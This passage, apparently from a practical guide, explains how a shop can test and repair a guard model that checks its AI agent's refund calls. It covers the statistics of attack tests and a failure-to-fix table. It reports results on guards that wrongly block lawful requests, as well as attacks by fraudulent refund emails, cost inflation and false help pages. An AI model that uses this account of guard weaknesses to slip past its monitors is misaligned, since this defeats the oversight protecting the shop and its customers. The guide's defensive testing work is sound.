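In a second invented example, the shop makes 50 independent attempts to obtain a fraudulent refund and the guard stops them all. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^50. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

A guard that lets through almost 6% of attacks could therefore pass this test. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound. To bring it below 1%, the shop would need 299 attempts with no successful attack. The same calculation applies to legitimate tasks. A guard that blocks none of 50 in testing might still block 5.8% in use, or about 580 a month in the first example.

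The attempts also have to be independent. The shop might learn little more from fifty rewordings of five basic emails than from five attempts, and no successes in five attempts gives an upper bound of 45% on the attack success rate. *Task Success Is Not Enough* allows for this by basing its error margins on the 47 templates behind its 201 tasks. Even a correct bound covers only attacks like those in the sample, and an adaptive attacker will look for a different kind.

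### From a failed test to a control

To make failures traceable, the shop should log each proposed call, the records the guard read, the rule that decided the case, the verdict and the actual effect. *LEANGUARD* (2026) sorts forbidden calls by the part of a guard that should catch them. It separates a call that doesn't suit the current state from one that comes too early in a sequence and one that lacks authority. A similar list for the shop covers both kinds of error:

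| What the log shows | What to change |
|---|---|
| A refund ran, but the guard has no entry for it | Send every call to that tool through the guard |
| The guard allowed a refund with no return scan | Add the scan to the task policy |
| The guard allowed a second refund on one order | Correct the order rule or the expiry rule |
| The guard accepted an approval from a customer's email | Accept approvals only from the approval log |
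| An email to Ana contained Ben's details | Correct the data labels or the list of permitted readers |
| The guard refused a refund despite a valid scan | Correct the rule that refused it |
| The guard gave no readable verdict | Repair its output format, then test its decisions again |

An agent can look very secure just because its software can't read the model's verdicts. In one of Jing and colleagues' tests, a small model had to give its findings and evidence along with its decision. No forbidden operation ran, but only 10 of the 80 lawful ones did. The model correctly refused 22 of the forbidden operations, and the other 58 were stopped only because the software couldn't read its answer. When the researchers forced the output into a fixed format, 71 of the lawful operations ran, and still none of the forbidden ones did.

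The AgentFence results help separate failures that tighter settings can fix from those that need a different design. Looser settings raised the break rate of attacks that run up costs from 0.58 to 0.81, so lower spending and retry limits should help against these attacks. The looser settings changed the break rate for false information in retrieved documents by less than 0.10. If a false help page misleads the shop's agent, a lower spending limit will reduce the loss, but the guard needs a trustworthy record to prevent the loss altogether.

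Adding a second reviewer can do more harm than good. In another of Jing and colleagues' tests, one model wrongly approved only 1 of 448 forbidden requests. A second reviewer caught that mistake but also vetoed 171 lawful requests that the first had approved.

After any repair, the shop should rerun both halves of the failed pair and run a fixed list of legitimate tasks that must still work. Jing and colleagues recommend choosing this list before making the change and not letting new successes offset a lost one. In five of six comparisons, switching to the fixed output format made some legitimate requests succeed and others fail, which the totals alone would not have shown. The shop's list might include an ordinary refund, a refund for a parcel the courier lost, and a refund the manager approved by phone and logged the same day.
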